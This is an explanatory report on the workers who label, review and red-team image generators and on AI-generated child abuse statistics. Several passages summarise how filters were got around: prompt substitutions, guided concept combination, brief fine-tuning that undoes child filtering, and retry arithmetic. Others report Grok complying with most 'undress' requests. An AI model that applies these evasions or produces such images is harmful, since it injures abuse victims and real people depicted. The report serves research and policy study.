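In November 2026, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, OpenAI announced a new tool for detecting CSAM. The model card for its image classifier (OpenAI, 2026) has sections on the data's composition and handling, and on the classifier's performance for different demographic groups. Kale and colleagues want governments to require developers to disclose whether they filtered their training data for CSAM. Such a rule would help people judge whether a model is safe, but would not by itself reveal anything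 about the people who trained the filter.

Workers have described labelling harmful images in more detail, but the work they describe isn't always for filters. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told AFP that labellers had to zoom in on the wounds of dead people and draw outlines around them. He said they spent whole days looking at bodies and crime scenes without mental health support. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), which carries the AFP story, gives the example of a generative AI system that needs annotated examples to learn to write autopsy reports.

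In that example, the labels help a system learn from gruesome material, whereas labels for a filter help a developer remove it. This matters when estimating how much harm people suffer to make image generators safe, because work like this would exist even if nobody filtered anything. The purpose of the labels makes little difference to the labeller, though. Outlining a wound may even be worse than labelling an image for a filter, because the labeller has to look closely at the most upsetting part of the image, while a filter label may need only a glance.

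### What the labelling achieves

OpenAI had some evidence that its filters worked. It trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered. When OpenAI prompted both for explicit or graphic images, the model trained on filtered data generally produced less of that content.

The filters also removed things OpenAI wanted to keep. They cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and "man" by 6%, possibly because the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often. When OpenAI prompted the filtered model with "a ceo", nearly all the people in the images were men. The company reduced this bias by giving extra weight to the kinds of images the filters had removed too often. It also said better filters would let it recover some of the lost data. One way to improve a filter is to label more borderline images, so a developer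 that wants a less biased model has a reason to show people more potentially harmful images.

OpenAI extended its training-data filters for its next model, DALL-E 3, but early versions could still generate nudity and sexual content. Testers could get around restrictions by describing something harmless that looks the same in a picture, such as "red liquid" instead of "blood". OpenAI also added filters for prompts and finished images.

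This is partly because a model can combine things it learned separately, as Kale and colleagues found with blond hair and glasses. They also measured how few examples this takes by keeping 4,000 faces with one hair colour in the training data and varying the number of faces with glasses.

A filter that keeps the number of examples below some threshold can look effective when people use a model normally, yet fail against someone who knows how to steer it. In the researchers' test with blond hair, the model produced blond hair and glasses together in about 0.1% of images when the training data had 750 faces with glasses, and in 1.5% when it had 1,000. In a similar test with black hair, they guided the model towards one feature for the first part of the generation process and the other feature for the rest. The model then produced the combination more than a quarter of the time with only 250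 faces with glasses in the training data, and in roughly one image in ten with 64.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on text-to-image models in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. To stop a model from combining children with sexual content, a developer can try to remove images of either one from the training data. The researchers chose to remove images of children, because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". As a lawful stand-in for CSAM, they tested whether the models would produce images of a child wearing glasses.

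Training a filter to remove images of children would probably be much easier on the people who label the data than training one to remove sexual content. They would mostly look at ordinary photographs of families and schools rather than pornography, though some of the photographs could still be abusive.

Creţu and colleagues tried more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children. The highest detection rate on either of their two test datasets was 93.9%, but that detector also flagged 35% of the images without children. On a larger dataset of 34 million images, the detector they used caught about 87% of the images of children and missed an estimated 519,000. Finding those by hand would mean looking through about 25 million images it had not flagged, which would take about 35,000 hours at five seconds each.

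The researchers then calculated how many attempts a user would need. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With a success rate of one in five, for example, a user would have a 93% chance of getting the image within 12 attempts. If a filter cut the success rate to one in fifty, the user would need about 130 attempts for the same chance. A suitable computer generates an image in seconds, so those attempts might take a determined offender a few minutes or an hour.

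In the experiments, filtering made it harder to generate a child wearing glasses, but users needed at most 12 prompts to succeed with high probability. The children also looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered models, but an image of a teenager can still be CSAM. The filtered models were also worse at generating harmless images, such as playgrounds or young women.

Anyone who could download a filtered model could undo most of the protection. The researchers trained the filtered models further on 1,000 images of children, which took 16 minutes. The models then needed about as many prompts as the unfiltered ones, and the children looked only about two years older. Further training could also enable a model to generate children even if its original data had none. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods of filtering out children give limited protection when a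 company keeps a model's weights private, and none when it releases them.

Glasses are an imperfect substitute for sexual content, and the models were much smaller than commercial ones. Filtering would probably be less effective on larger datasets, since the same detector would miss more images of children. Removing every image of a person might work better. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers did this and could not get the model to produce people, but few customers would want such a generator.

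The results are a weak argument for asking people to label harmful images to stop determined offenders, at least for models that anyone can download. There is a better argument for labeling to prevent accidental harm. If filtering makes a generator less likely to return a violent or sexual image for an innocent prompt, it protects ordinary users and the workers who rate the generator's outputs. OpenAI gave accidental images as one of its reasons for filtering, but its published comparison covered only requests for explicit or graphic content, so it doesn't show how many unwanted images other people would avoid seeing if workers labeled a few thousand.

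## Who sees the harmful images that generators produce?

Usually the only person who sees a harmful image from a generator is the user who asked for it. When a company runs the generator as a service, software checks most of the output and staff look at a small part of it. How much harmful material the staff see depends mostly on how many people use the service and what its rules allow. Other people see harmful images because they rate the generator's output to improve it, or test it by trying to make it produce them. Testers also have to think of the harmful images themselves.

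### How a picture reaches a reviewer

A service can check for harmful content twice. One classifier scores the user's written request, and the service refuses if the score is too high. Otherwise the generator makes the picture, and a second classifier scores that before the user receives it. A block needs no human involvement, so a filter can reject a million pictures without anyone at the company seeing one. Staff become involved when the developer doesn't trust the score enough to act on it, or when somebody objects to the result. This can happen in several ways:

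- **Flagged images.** A developer can set two thresholds, so that software blocks the highest scores and a person checks the scores just below them. A developer may also want a person to check before it closes someone's account.
- **Appeals.** A user complains that the software blocked a harmless picture, and a reviewer has to look at it to find out.
- **User reports.** Someone complains about a picture that the filter let through.
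- **Legal reports.** American law requires AI providers to report CSAM, as Kale and colleagues note, and an employee may look at a suspected case before the company reports it.

These routes probably expose reviewers to different images. Appeals likely include many harmless ones, because people have more reason to appeal when the software was wrong. User reports likely include more harmful ones, because someone has already looked at the image and objected.

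Staff also check samples of the software's decisions. xAI's *Senior Analyst* (2026), an advertisement from Elon Musk's AI company, describes a job dealing with child sexual exploitation on the social network X and on Grok, the company's chatbot and image generator. The analyst processes appeals, audits automated decisions and labels cases to improve the company's defences. The pay is $43.75 to $62.50 an hour, and the advertisement warns of pornography, violent threats and other graphic images.

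Companies still need people to review generated images because classifiers make mistakes. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe and resolved disagreements by discussion. The researchers then ran three existing classifiers on the same images. The best matched the human labels on 89.2% of them and the worst on 59.0%. The images came from a study of safety risks, so the error rates could be quite different for images made by ordinary users.

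Researchers who build filters also need human judgments, which they often get from paid or volunteer participants instead of safety staff. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) tests a method for catching harmful video while a model is still generating it. To check results measured by an automatic judge, the researchers asked 50 people to review 790 video segments. At least three people judged each segment, an average of at least 47 segments per person. By the participants' judgments, the method cut average exposure from 48.6 frames to 3.1. The participants saw each segment as six still frames in a single picture, so they did not have to watch the moving video.

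### The DALL-E 2 preview in numbers

In spring 2022, OpenAI let a limited number of trusted users try its image generator, DALL-E 2. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reports that these users had made over 3 million images. Less than 0.05% of the images they downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible violations of OpenAI's content policy, and reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags.

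For every million images downloaded or shared, reviewers would therefore have looked at fewer than 500 and confirmed fewer than about 150 violations. Reviewing 500 images at 20 seconds each takes 2.8 hours. The Meta moderator in Nairobi whose employer expected a decision every 55 seconds would have handled more than 500 posts in one shift. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million images, there would have been fewer than 1,500 flags.

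The figures also show why OpenAI used human reviewers. It closed the account of anyone whose violation the reviewers confirmed. If software had closed accounts automatically, about 350 of every 500 closures would have been mistakes.

These numbers are a poor guide to what generators produce today. The users were a select group who knew that OpenAI was watching. The flag rate leaves out pictures that users discarded and harmful pictures that nobody flagged. Jang didn't say how many of the confirmed violations were graphic, so the reviewers may have seen far fewer than 150 disturbing images per million.

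### More users and looser rules

If the flag rate stays the same, the number of reviews grows in proportion to the number of images. According to a news report in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days last winter. That is more than DALL-E 2's users had made when OpenAI published its figures. At DALL-E 2's flag rate, Grok's images would lead to at most about 2,200 reviews.

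But the flag rate may have been different, because the two companies had very different rules. The same report estimates that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. There is no sign that xAI tried to have a person review each of those posts, which at 20 seconds per post would have taken 10,000 hours, or about 139 people working eight hours a day for all nine days.

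A strict policy is easier to automate. A service that bans all nudity can block every picture that looks like nudity and accept that this will also block some paintings and beach photographs. A service that allows adult nudity has to work out whether the person in the picture is an adult, and whether the picture shows a real person who never agreed to it. Software finds this harder to judge, and often people do too. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told Business Insider (2025) that a company without a hard line faces "a more complex problem with more gray areas".

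The table compares the two policies. The first row uses the upper limit from the DALL-E 2 preview. The second row assumes that half of all images are sexual and that software can't determine the person's age or identity in 2% of those.

| | Reviews per 1 million images | Reviews per 100 million images | Hours for 100 million, at 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict policy, at DALL-E 2's rate | 500 | 50,000 | 278 |
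| Permissive policy (hypothetical) | 10,000 | 1 million | 5,556 |

Under these assumptions, the permissive service needs 20 times as many reviews. The reviews would also be worse for the reviewers, because every picture in the second row is sexual and they are looking for signs that it shows a child. The 2% figure is invented. The figure of one half is loosely based on a report by The Information, which Herald Business summarises, that more than half of Grok's traffic involved explicit material. That report relied on two former employees and counted role-play chats as well as pictures.

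Companies can avoid having people review doubtful pictures. They can let the pictures through, in which case users and victims see them instead, or block them all, which would annoy paying customers.

### What xAI's workers saw

The fullest accounts of looking at a generator's harmful output come from xAI workers. Business Insider interviewed more than 30 current and former workers for an investigation published in September 2025. According to Pathak's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Faces New Controversy*, twelve of them had encountered sexually explicit material, and some said that it included AI-generated CSAM.

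Most people who see the harmful images that generators produce were not hired as moderators. xAI, for example, employed hundreds of "AI tutors", data annotators who label Grok's output to improve it. They saw sexual material because users asked for it and because xAI wanted Grok to handle such requests better. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI faced internal controversy over ‘Project Rabbit’*, workers read semi-pornographic scripts and transcribed explicit conversations, material that one former worker called "basically audio porn".

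Others described images and videos as well as sound. In *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*, Tangermann quotes one worker who quit over the amount of upsetting material and another who said, "It actually made me sick." Some felt they were eavesdropping on users.

A few months later, the Washington Post published *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, for which Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin spoke to more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. One person who worked on Grok's image generator often saw requests to "undress" somebody, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. An annotator checking such a request could see both a real person's photograph and the fake nude made from it.

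Workers had limited ways to avoid the material. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI at first told people on several teams to skip sexual and other sensitive content. The rule was meant to avoid teaching Grok to produce such content and protected staff only incidentally, so they could easily lose that protection if the company wanted a different product. By summer 2025 xAI had changed the rule, and the person working on the image generator heard that labelling AI-generated nudes was now fine.

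xAI also asked workers to sign a waiver. It said that their jobs would expose them to sensitive, violent or sexual content that "may be disturbing, traumatising, and/or cause you psychological stress". The human resources department told the annotation team to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material. That gives new applicants a choice, but people already in the job had taken it before they knew.

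Annotators who turned down the explicit projects could still have encountered explicit material. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot linked to sexually explicit* (2025) says the agreements also covered general annotation, because explicit requests could appear there unpredictably.

If workers found CSAM, they had to flag it in an internal system, which quarantined it so that it wouldn't influence later training. More recently, they also had to tell a manager. This procedure protects the model and helps the company meet its legal duties, but it does little to help the workers, who have to recognise an image before they can flag it.

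The figure of 12 out of 30 can't be used to estimate how many xAI workers saw such things, because people with a bad experience have more reason to talk to a reporter. xAI had also laid off 500 workers that same month, many of whom probably had a grievance. Neither investigation measured symptoms. But the Post obtained the waiver, and two former employees confirmed receiving it, so xAI clearly expected its annotators to see disturbing material.

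Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's detailed request for comment. Musk has said he is "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", which is hard to reconcile with workers' accounts of finding AI-generated CSAM months earlier. After Oregon and Virginia sued in November 2026, xAI, by then part of Musk's company SpaceX, blamed users who had worked to get around its safeguards. It also said it had tightened its protections and kept testing them, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026).

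Much of this exposure did not come from work to make a generator safe. xAI's annotators saw sexual material partly because the company wanted to sell such material.

### Imagining the image as well as seeing it

Red-teamers have to imagine a harmful image before they see it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* calls their work "interactional labor", because they play the part of malicious users. A red-teamer checking whether a model will produce racist propaganda may spend the day trying to think and write like a white supremacist.

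Red-teaming image generators should in some ways be easier than moderation. Red-teamers know roughly what to expect and that the images don't record real events. They can often choose the next test, whereas moderators generally can't skip an item. But the images can still stay with them. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who wrote about their own red-teaming in the Boston Globe in 2024, described an image of a dead face held up by its hair and expected to remember it "for way too long".

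Red-teamers face the added danger of guilt. Psychologists use the term moral injury for the lasting guilt or shame that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. A moderator may feel it after failing to stop something, but a red-teamer has caused the harmful image to be made, even though that was the job.

*AURA* (2024), a study of people who work with harmful content for AI companies, found that the better red-teamers were at getting a model to produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. This is unusual, because people in most jobs take some pride in doing them well. It could also matter clinically, because negative thoughts about oneself were among the strongest predictors of symptoms in Gauthier and colleagues' surveys of moderators, although such thoughts may themselves be symptoms.

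Some of the red-teamers used a prepared list of prompts, so they only had to enter the prompts and judge the results. One participant found it reassuring to think, "I didn't come up with this." Testers who use a list don't have to imagine the harmful image themselves, although they still see it. However, a fixed list can only test for things that somebody has already thought of.

### How strong is the evidence on red-teamers?

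*When Testing AI Tests Us* argues that red-teaming can cause moral injury, nightmares, intrusive thoughts, hypervigilance and symptoms of PTSD. Red-teamers have reported all of these in earlier interviews and in the press. To explain why, the paper relies mainly on research into other people who take an active part in something distressing:

| Group | Finding | Difference from red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
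| American veterans who killed in war | More PTSD symptoms, after adjusting for their exposure to violence | They killed real people |
| Slaughterhouse workers | More depression and anxiety, and intrusive thoughts | They killed real animals |
| Volunteers told to give electric shocks to a virtual woman | Signs of stress, although they knew she wasn't real | The stress was a reaction to one experiment |

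The last of these, a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, is the closest comparison. Volunteers gave a virtual woman shocks whenever she got a memory question wrong. Some could see and hear her, while others communicated with her only by text. Both groups showed signs of stress, though the text group showed less, and the experiment doesn't show that anyone became ill. The results suggest that knowing something is artificial doesn't fully protect people, and that testing an image generator may be more stressful than testing a chatbot.

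The veterans' results are stronger evidence that causing harm can be worse than seeing it, because the researchers accounted for the veterans' exposure to violence. But a red-teamer kills nobody and usually believes that the work protects people. The comparison alone doesn't show whether that belief more often prevents much of the guilt or fails to help.

The paper also gets a figure about moderators wrong. It says that 93.1% of the 188 people in the Spence group's online survey had moderate to severe distress, but the survey found 34.6%. The argument about red-teamers doesn't depend on this figure, but anyone who used the wrong figure as a benchmark would greatly overstate the risk.

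Other researchers broadly agree that red-teamers and moderators have similar problems. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) cites a study that found similar psychological difficulties among red-teamers, moderators and data labellers. It adds that a red-team operation succeeds by uncovering more harmful material, so the worst results are also the most useful. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) brought together academics and researchers from OpenAI and Microsoft. Kale and colleagues cite it on the additional risks to testers' wellbeing.

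*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic, reports the most positive results. Anthropic paid some people to attack a chatbot and others to review the conversations. Before the study, the researchers interviewed trust-and-safety professionals about how to protect workers. The researchers paid workers for their time instead of setting quotas and suggested that they alternate with less harmful tasks. They also surveyed the reviewers' wellbeing, at first after every 100 conversations. The reviewers generally enjoyed the work, and one wrote, "These tasks are so fun".

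Those results are good evidence that red-teaming needn't be miserable, but the material was text, so they tell us little about image generators. Reviewers who hated the task could also have left before answering many surveys, and those who stayed were giving their answers to the people who paid them. Still, the reviewers had better conditions than most moderators, which may partly explain why they were happier.

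None of this research shows what share of red-teamers become ill. Kale and colleagues list the effect of AI-generated CSAM on red-teamers as an open problem. They note that a proper study would need AI companies and red-teaming firms to cooperate, and these may have no incentive to do so. For now, it is reasonable to assume that each disturbing image poses a similar risk to a red-teamer as to a moderator, though red-teamers may also feel guilt. The number of such images a typical red-teamer sees probably matters more, but it is unknown.

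### Testing for an image that nobody may make

Most testers don't see the worst images because the law only allows them to test lawful substitutes for CSAM. Even a good substitute may not reveal what offenders could do with a model. Kale and colleagues warn that red-teamers' requests may not resemble what offenders type. Most organisations can't see real offenders' material, and those that can see it have no public benchmark to compare their tools against. Offenders also change their methods, so a test can soon be out of date.

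After release, other people may find what the testers missed. A user might report an image, or an annotator who expected an ordinary picture might open it, as happened at xAI. The ban on testing therefore probably moves some exposure from testers, who could at least prepare for it, to people who can't, though nobody has measured how much. Even if a company's testers are never exposed to CSAM, its other workers may be, though this isn't an argument for having more people generate it.

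Developers can lawfully test for most other harmful images directly. For example, a tester can ask a model to draw a realistic torture scene, but then has to look at whatever it produces.

### Who warns the people who do one task?

Many people who write or rate harmful content find the work on crowdsourcing platforms, websites where researchers and companies pay strangers for short tasks. They finish the task the same day, without ever joining a red team or signing a contract with an AI company. The person who designs the task decides what to tell them before they start.

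For *Locating Risk* (2025), Qian, Shaw and colleagues interviewed 23 of these task designers. Sixteen worked in industry and seven in universities, and all but one were in the United States. Nine had designed tasks with violent or graphic content, and nine had asked workers to write prompts meant to make a model produce harmful output.

The designers had no shared standard for what was too distressing. One assumed that people who work online were already used to harmful content and were "not getting new revelations about how the internet works". Another reviewed examples with colleagues to agree on a limit before posting anything. A third decided whether a warning was necessary based on the proportion of the content that was negative. This is a poor test, since a worker may be unable to forget a single picture, even if it is only one in a hundred.

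The designers' warnings varied just as much. Some thought an accurate task description was enough, and one used search keywords such as "toxicity" to hint at what the task contained. Another wrote that there might be "sensitive or controversial material", which could mean anything from swearing to a beheading. A few named the content or its possible effects, such as fear and depression. Designers sometimes kept warnings vague because they worried a clear one would put people off or change how they answered.

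If the people most upset by violence all decline the work after a warning, those who remain may judge violent pictures more leniently, and a filter trained on their labels could miss some of those pictures. But poor warnings can spoil the data too. One designer noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn workers properly, which may mean that the workers had stopped paying attention. This was one person's impression and not an experiment.

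Workers could usually quit, but sometimes they lost their pay if they did. One designer asked people before the task whether they wanted to continue and let them withdraw without penalty. Another told workers that they could quit at any time without it counting against them, but didn't pay those who quit early. Losing pay makes quitting hardest for the workers who most need the money. If a task pays $5 for rating 100 pictures and the 90th is unbearable, the worker has to look at ten more or lose the $5.

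Designers also differed over whether to ask workers if the task had harmed them. One stopped asking for feedback, believing that workers exaggerate their complaints. Another asked, and a worker said the content had given him PTSD. That isn't a diagnosis, but it shocked the designer, who would never have known without asking. Others offered a helpline or other support after the task.

Twenty-three volunteers can't show how common these practices are. Designers who agree to discuss workers' wellbeing probably care about it more than most, so it is more worrying that some of them gave vague warnings or none. One-off tasks also leave almost no record of harm. A moderator's employer could count sick days, but nobody records it when a person rates 50 violent pictures in one evening and then sleeps badly for a month.

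### What developers disclose

Developers often publish a model card or system card, a document that describes how a model works, what its risks are and how the developer tested it. Kale and colleagues looked for cards for 14 image and video generators chosen from popular rankings. They checked whether each card reported any evaluation concerning children, explicit sexual content or CSAM.

| What the public documents cover | Generators |
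|---|---|
| Children, explicit content and CSAM | Sora, Sora 2 |
| Explicit content only | DALL-E 3 |
| None of the three | Imagen 4, Veo 3.1, FLUX.1, DeepSeek Janus, SDXL, Z-Image |
| No card found | Runway Gen 4.5, Grok Imagine, Midjourney, Pika, Luma |

Only three of the 14 systems audited had a card that covered sexual content, and all three were OpenAI's. Midjourney and Grok Imagine had no card, though both are widely used. The audit covered only public documents, so it does not show how good a company's safeguards are, whether the company published a detailed card or none.

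The researchers looked for information about child safety and did not check what the cards disclose about workers. A developer could therefore do well in this audit without publishing how many people tested the model, how many flagged pictures its staff open, or what support they get.

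## What do generated images change for moderators, hotlines and police?

When a generator's filter fails, people outside the company, such as social network moderators, hotline analysts and police officers, may have to review the picture. Generated images give them more new material to look at. They also have to consider whether the child in the picture exists, which was rarely in doubt with photographs. But the best-known statistics greatly overstate how many generated images reach the hotlines, because most of the reports they count were about something else.

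### Eleven days of Grok

Grok can post the images it makes directly on X. From 29 December 2025 it posted huge numbers of sexualised images there, including "undressed" versions of photographs of real people. The usual estimate, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), is 3 million in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The CCDH is a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse.

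The CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 of the more than 4.6 million images that Grok had posted publicly and classified the sample with the help of AI, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in the sample were sexualised. The CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children. Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X, which gives estimated totals of about 3 million sexualised images and about 23,000 sexualised images of children.

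The sample included only 101 images of children, so by chance alone the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Misjudged ages could cause an error of similar size. If 20 of the 101 were young-looking adults, the estimate would be about 4,600 too high. "Sexualised" is also a broader category than CSAM, so 23,000 is not a count of illegal images. On the other hand, the sample left out anything that Grok made but did not post on X.

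The New York Times made a separate estimate, which appears in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives. It ran two AI models on 525,000 of Grok's posts from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to find sexual images, then checked a selection by hand. This produced the figure of 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The two estimates cover different dates and different people, so neither can exactly confirm the other, but both are in the millions.

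X restricted the feature on 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, but people could reportedly still use the separate Grok app to undress people in images.

### Who has to look when a filter fails

If Grok posts a picture that a filter should have blocked, users may report it and a moderator may have to open it. Suspected CSAM then goes to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American hotline, where analysts may examine it before police do.

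xAI's reports to NCMEC have risen sharply. Fernández (2026), who runs the company's government affairs in the Americas, told the Senate that it made over 135,000 reports in 2025 and another 127,000 by 22 April 2026. That is an increase from about 370 a day to more than 1,100. He didn't say how many concerned generated images or connect the rise with the events of January. Better detection, or more caution after a scandal, could also have produced it.

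At first, police could do little with most of these reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) includes NCMEC's finding that more than 90% of xAI's reports in 2025 originally had too little information about the user to act on. After NCMEC complained, xAI resubmitted more detailed reports on 28,255 users.

A new image, such as one a generator has just made, takes more human work than an old one, because hash matching only recognises copies of files that NCMEC's analysts have already labelled. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, images of one abused child have appeared in its reports more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Just under half of the 29.4 million images that companies sent in 2025 were unique, so software could handle many of the others.

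Analysts also look at a file at least three times before NCMEC adds its hash to the list it shares with companies. If all 23,000 of Grok's suspected images of children had gone through that process, it would have required 69,000 viewings. At 20 seconds each, that is about 380 hours that a working filter would have saved. The real figure is probably much lower, since many of the images may not have been CSAM and there is no published count of how many reached NCMEC.

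Companies can pass on other harmful images in the same way. NCMEC complained that Discord, a chat platform, routinely sent it gore and adult material unrelated to children, which disrupted its staff's work and affected police officers. An analyst prepared to look at child abuse may therefore open a report and find a killing. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), NCMEC later said that all eight companies it had criticised, including Discord, Amazon and xAI, had significantly improved their reports.

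Better filters at companies like xAI would spare hotlines only some of this work. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline, has seen offenders on dark-web forums warn each other against Grok's image generator and similar online services, because the companies that run them could trace users. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that offenders prefer models they can download and run privately, without a company's filters.

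Hotline analysts may soon have to produce such images as well as remove them. The British government is introducing powers for bodies such as the IWF to test AI models, which the IWF welcomes because testing could catch unsafe models before release. Depending on how the tests work, some analysts could face the demands of red-teaming on top of their existing work.

### How many reports are really about generated images?

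NCMEC has published several totals for reports connected with generative AI, and they are hard to reconcile:

| Period | Reports connected with generative AI |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 |
| January to June 2024 | 6,835 |
| All of 2024 | 67,000 |
| January to June 2025 | 440,419 |
| All of 2025, first version | 1.5 million |
| All of 2025, later version | More than 400,000 |

Kale and colleagues give a different number, 7,000 reports for 2023 and 2024 together. It probably comes from NCMEC's *The Growing Concerns of Generative AI and Child Sexual Exploitation* (2024), published that December, which mentions "more than 7,000" reports over two years. That can't be the full total, because NCMEC's later figures are 4,700 reports for 2023 and, in *Spike in online crimes against children a wake-up call* (2025), 6,835 for the first half of 2024, or more than 11,500 together. The 2024 article may have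 used a narrower definition or an old count. For 2024, 67,000 is the better figure.

Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces the confusion over the 2025 jump in reports to a single checkbox on the reporting form, labelled "Generative AI". Companies ticked it when a user had generated CSAM, when a user had typed a request for it, or when the company had found a possible match in a model's training data. The New York Times put the total for the first half of 2025 at 485,000, slightly above NCMEC's figure, and 380,000 of those reports came from Amazon's scans of training data. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

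The total for 2024 may have the same problem on a smaller scale. Amazon's AI division made 30,759 reports that year. If it ticked the box on all of them, they would make up nearly half of the 67,000.

NCMEC has since divided the 2025 reports into categories. The first version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counted Amazon's reports separately, and a later version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* leaves them out:

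| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users who used AI on a CSAM file, for example to alter it, without a text prompt | 145,000+ |
| Users who uploaded a file and typed a prompt to try to make CSAM | 30,000+ |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ |
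| Other exploitation, such as through chatbots | 3,000+ |
| Not enough information to tell | 133,000+ (first version), 200,000+ (later version) |

Only about 7,000 of these reports clearly concern somebody who had made or held AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC often quotes a figure of 182,000, which also includes reports about people who used AI on an existing file or tried to generate something from one. These are serious offences, but a person who uploads a photograph of abuse to an AI tool may not get a new image. The number of reports that involve a generated image is therefore above 7,000, but it is impossible to say how far above because a large group of reports contains too little information.

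File counts give a better idea of what analysts see. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. They labelled 14.6 million files of all kinds in 2025 alone, so even if all 158,000 had arrived that year, they would have made up about 1% of that total. Analysts may have missed some convincing fakes, but nearly all the abuse they labelled appears to have been real.

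### Did anyone look at Amazon's million files?

Probably nobody looked at most of Amazon's 1.1 million files before the company reported them. Pfefferkorn thought software had filed the reports automatically, given how many there were. NCMEC's staff couldn't look either, because the reports contained neither the files nor their hashes. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), the head of NCMEC's reporting line said Amazon had given it almost no information. The hotline therefore viewed almost none of the files behind the largest number in the statistics on AI and child abuse.

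Amazon had set its matching software to accept loose matches to avoid missing anything. Its staff or contractors later reviewed the reports, and in a letter to the Senate, Amazon (2026) said they had confirmed only 4,376 of 1,098,047 as CSAM. The company retracted the other 99.6%, which would explain why NCMEC's later total leaves them out.

Amazon didn't say who did the review or how many files they opened. If people looked at every file for five seconds, the work would have taken about 1,500 hours, and they would have seen CSAM about once every 21 minutes. They would have seen far less abuse than a hotline analyst does, but without knowing when the next image would appear. Even with hash matching, people have to look at a file unless the match is close enough to trust. Amazon says it has since added filters that produce far fewer false alarms.

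### The British figures

The IWF counts images and videos that its analysts have assessed, so its totals are much smaller than NCMEC's and refer more directly to generated material. In 2025 it found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse, 14% more than the year before, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*. The number of reports containing such material rose by 154%, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443.

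All three growth rates can be correct, because they measure different things. The 14% figure implies a total of about 7,000 in 2024, almost all still images. In 2025 the IWF found about 4,600 still images, roughly a third fewer, while videos rose from almost none to thousands. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* warns that its totals also depend on where analysts search and what the public reports. Analysts told the IWF that some offenders may have moved from images to video as better tools became available.

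The number of still images has since risen again. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF counted 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The rise is large, but it looks larger because the 2025 count was low.

The move to video may matter more to analysts than the total, because AI-generated videos are more likely than recordings of real events to show extreme abuse. The IWF put 65% of the AI-generated videos in its most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos it saw that year.

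### Is the child real?

Analysts used to recognise many generated images by their overly polished look, but this stopped being reliable in 2025, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Often they now know that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the victim from earlier material and know that the scene never happened. This doesn't help with a child whom they have never seen before. An unfamiliar image could show:

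- a child whom someone is abusing now
- a survivor whom police found years ago, in a scene that an offender has invented
- a real child whose ordinary photograph somebody has made sexual
- a child who doesn't exist

Police need to respond to these very differently. In the first case they should try to find the child immediately, but in the second a search could lead to an adult. The IWF describes a woman it calls Olivia, now in her twenties, who was sexually abused between the ages of three and eight. Offenders have trained add-ons for image generators on pictures of her abuse and shared them for free. Making such an add-on takes as few as 20 to 30 pictures and 15 minutes. One forum offered 202 of them in December 2025, including models of other known victims.

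If an analyst mistakes a generated child for a real one, police may spend days looking for somebody who doesn't exist. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) point out in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that checking whether an image is real takes time even when the analyst gets it right, which delays help for other children. Mistaking a real child for a generated one is worse, because police may put aside a picture of a child who is in danger.

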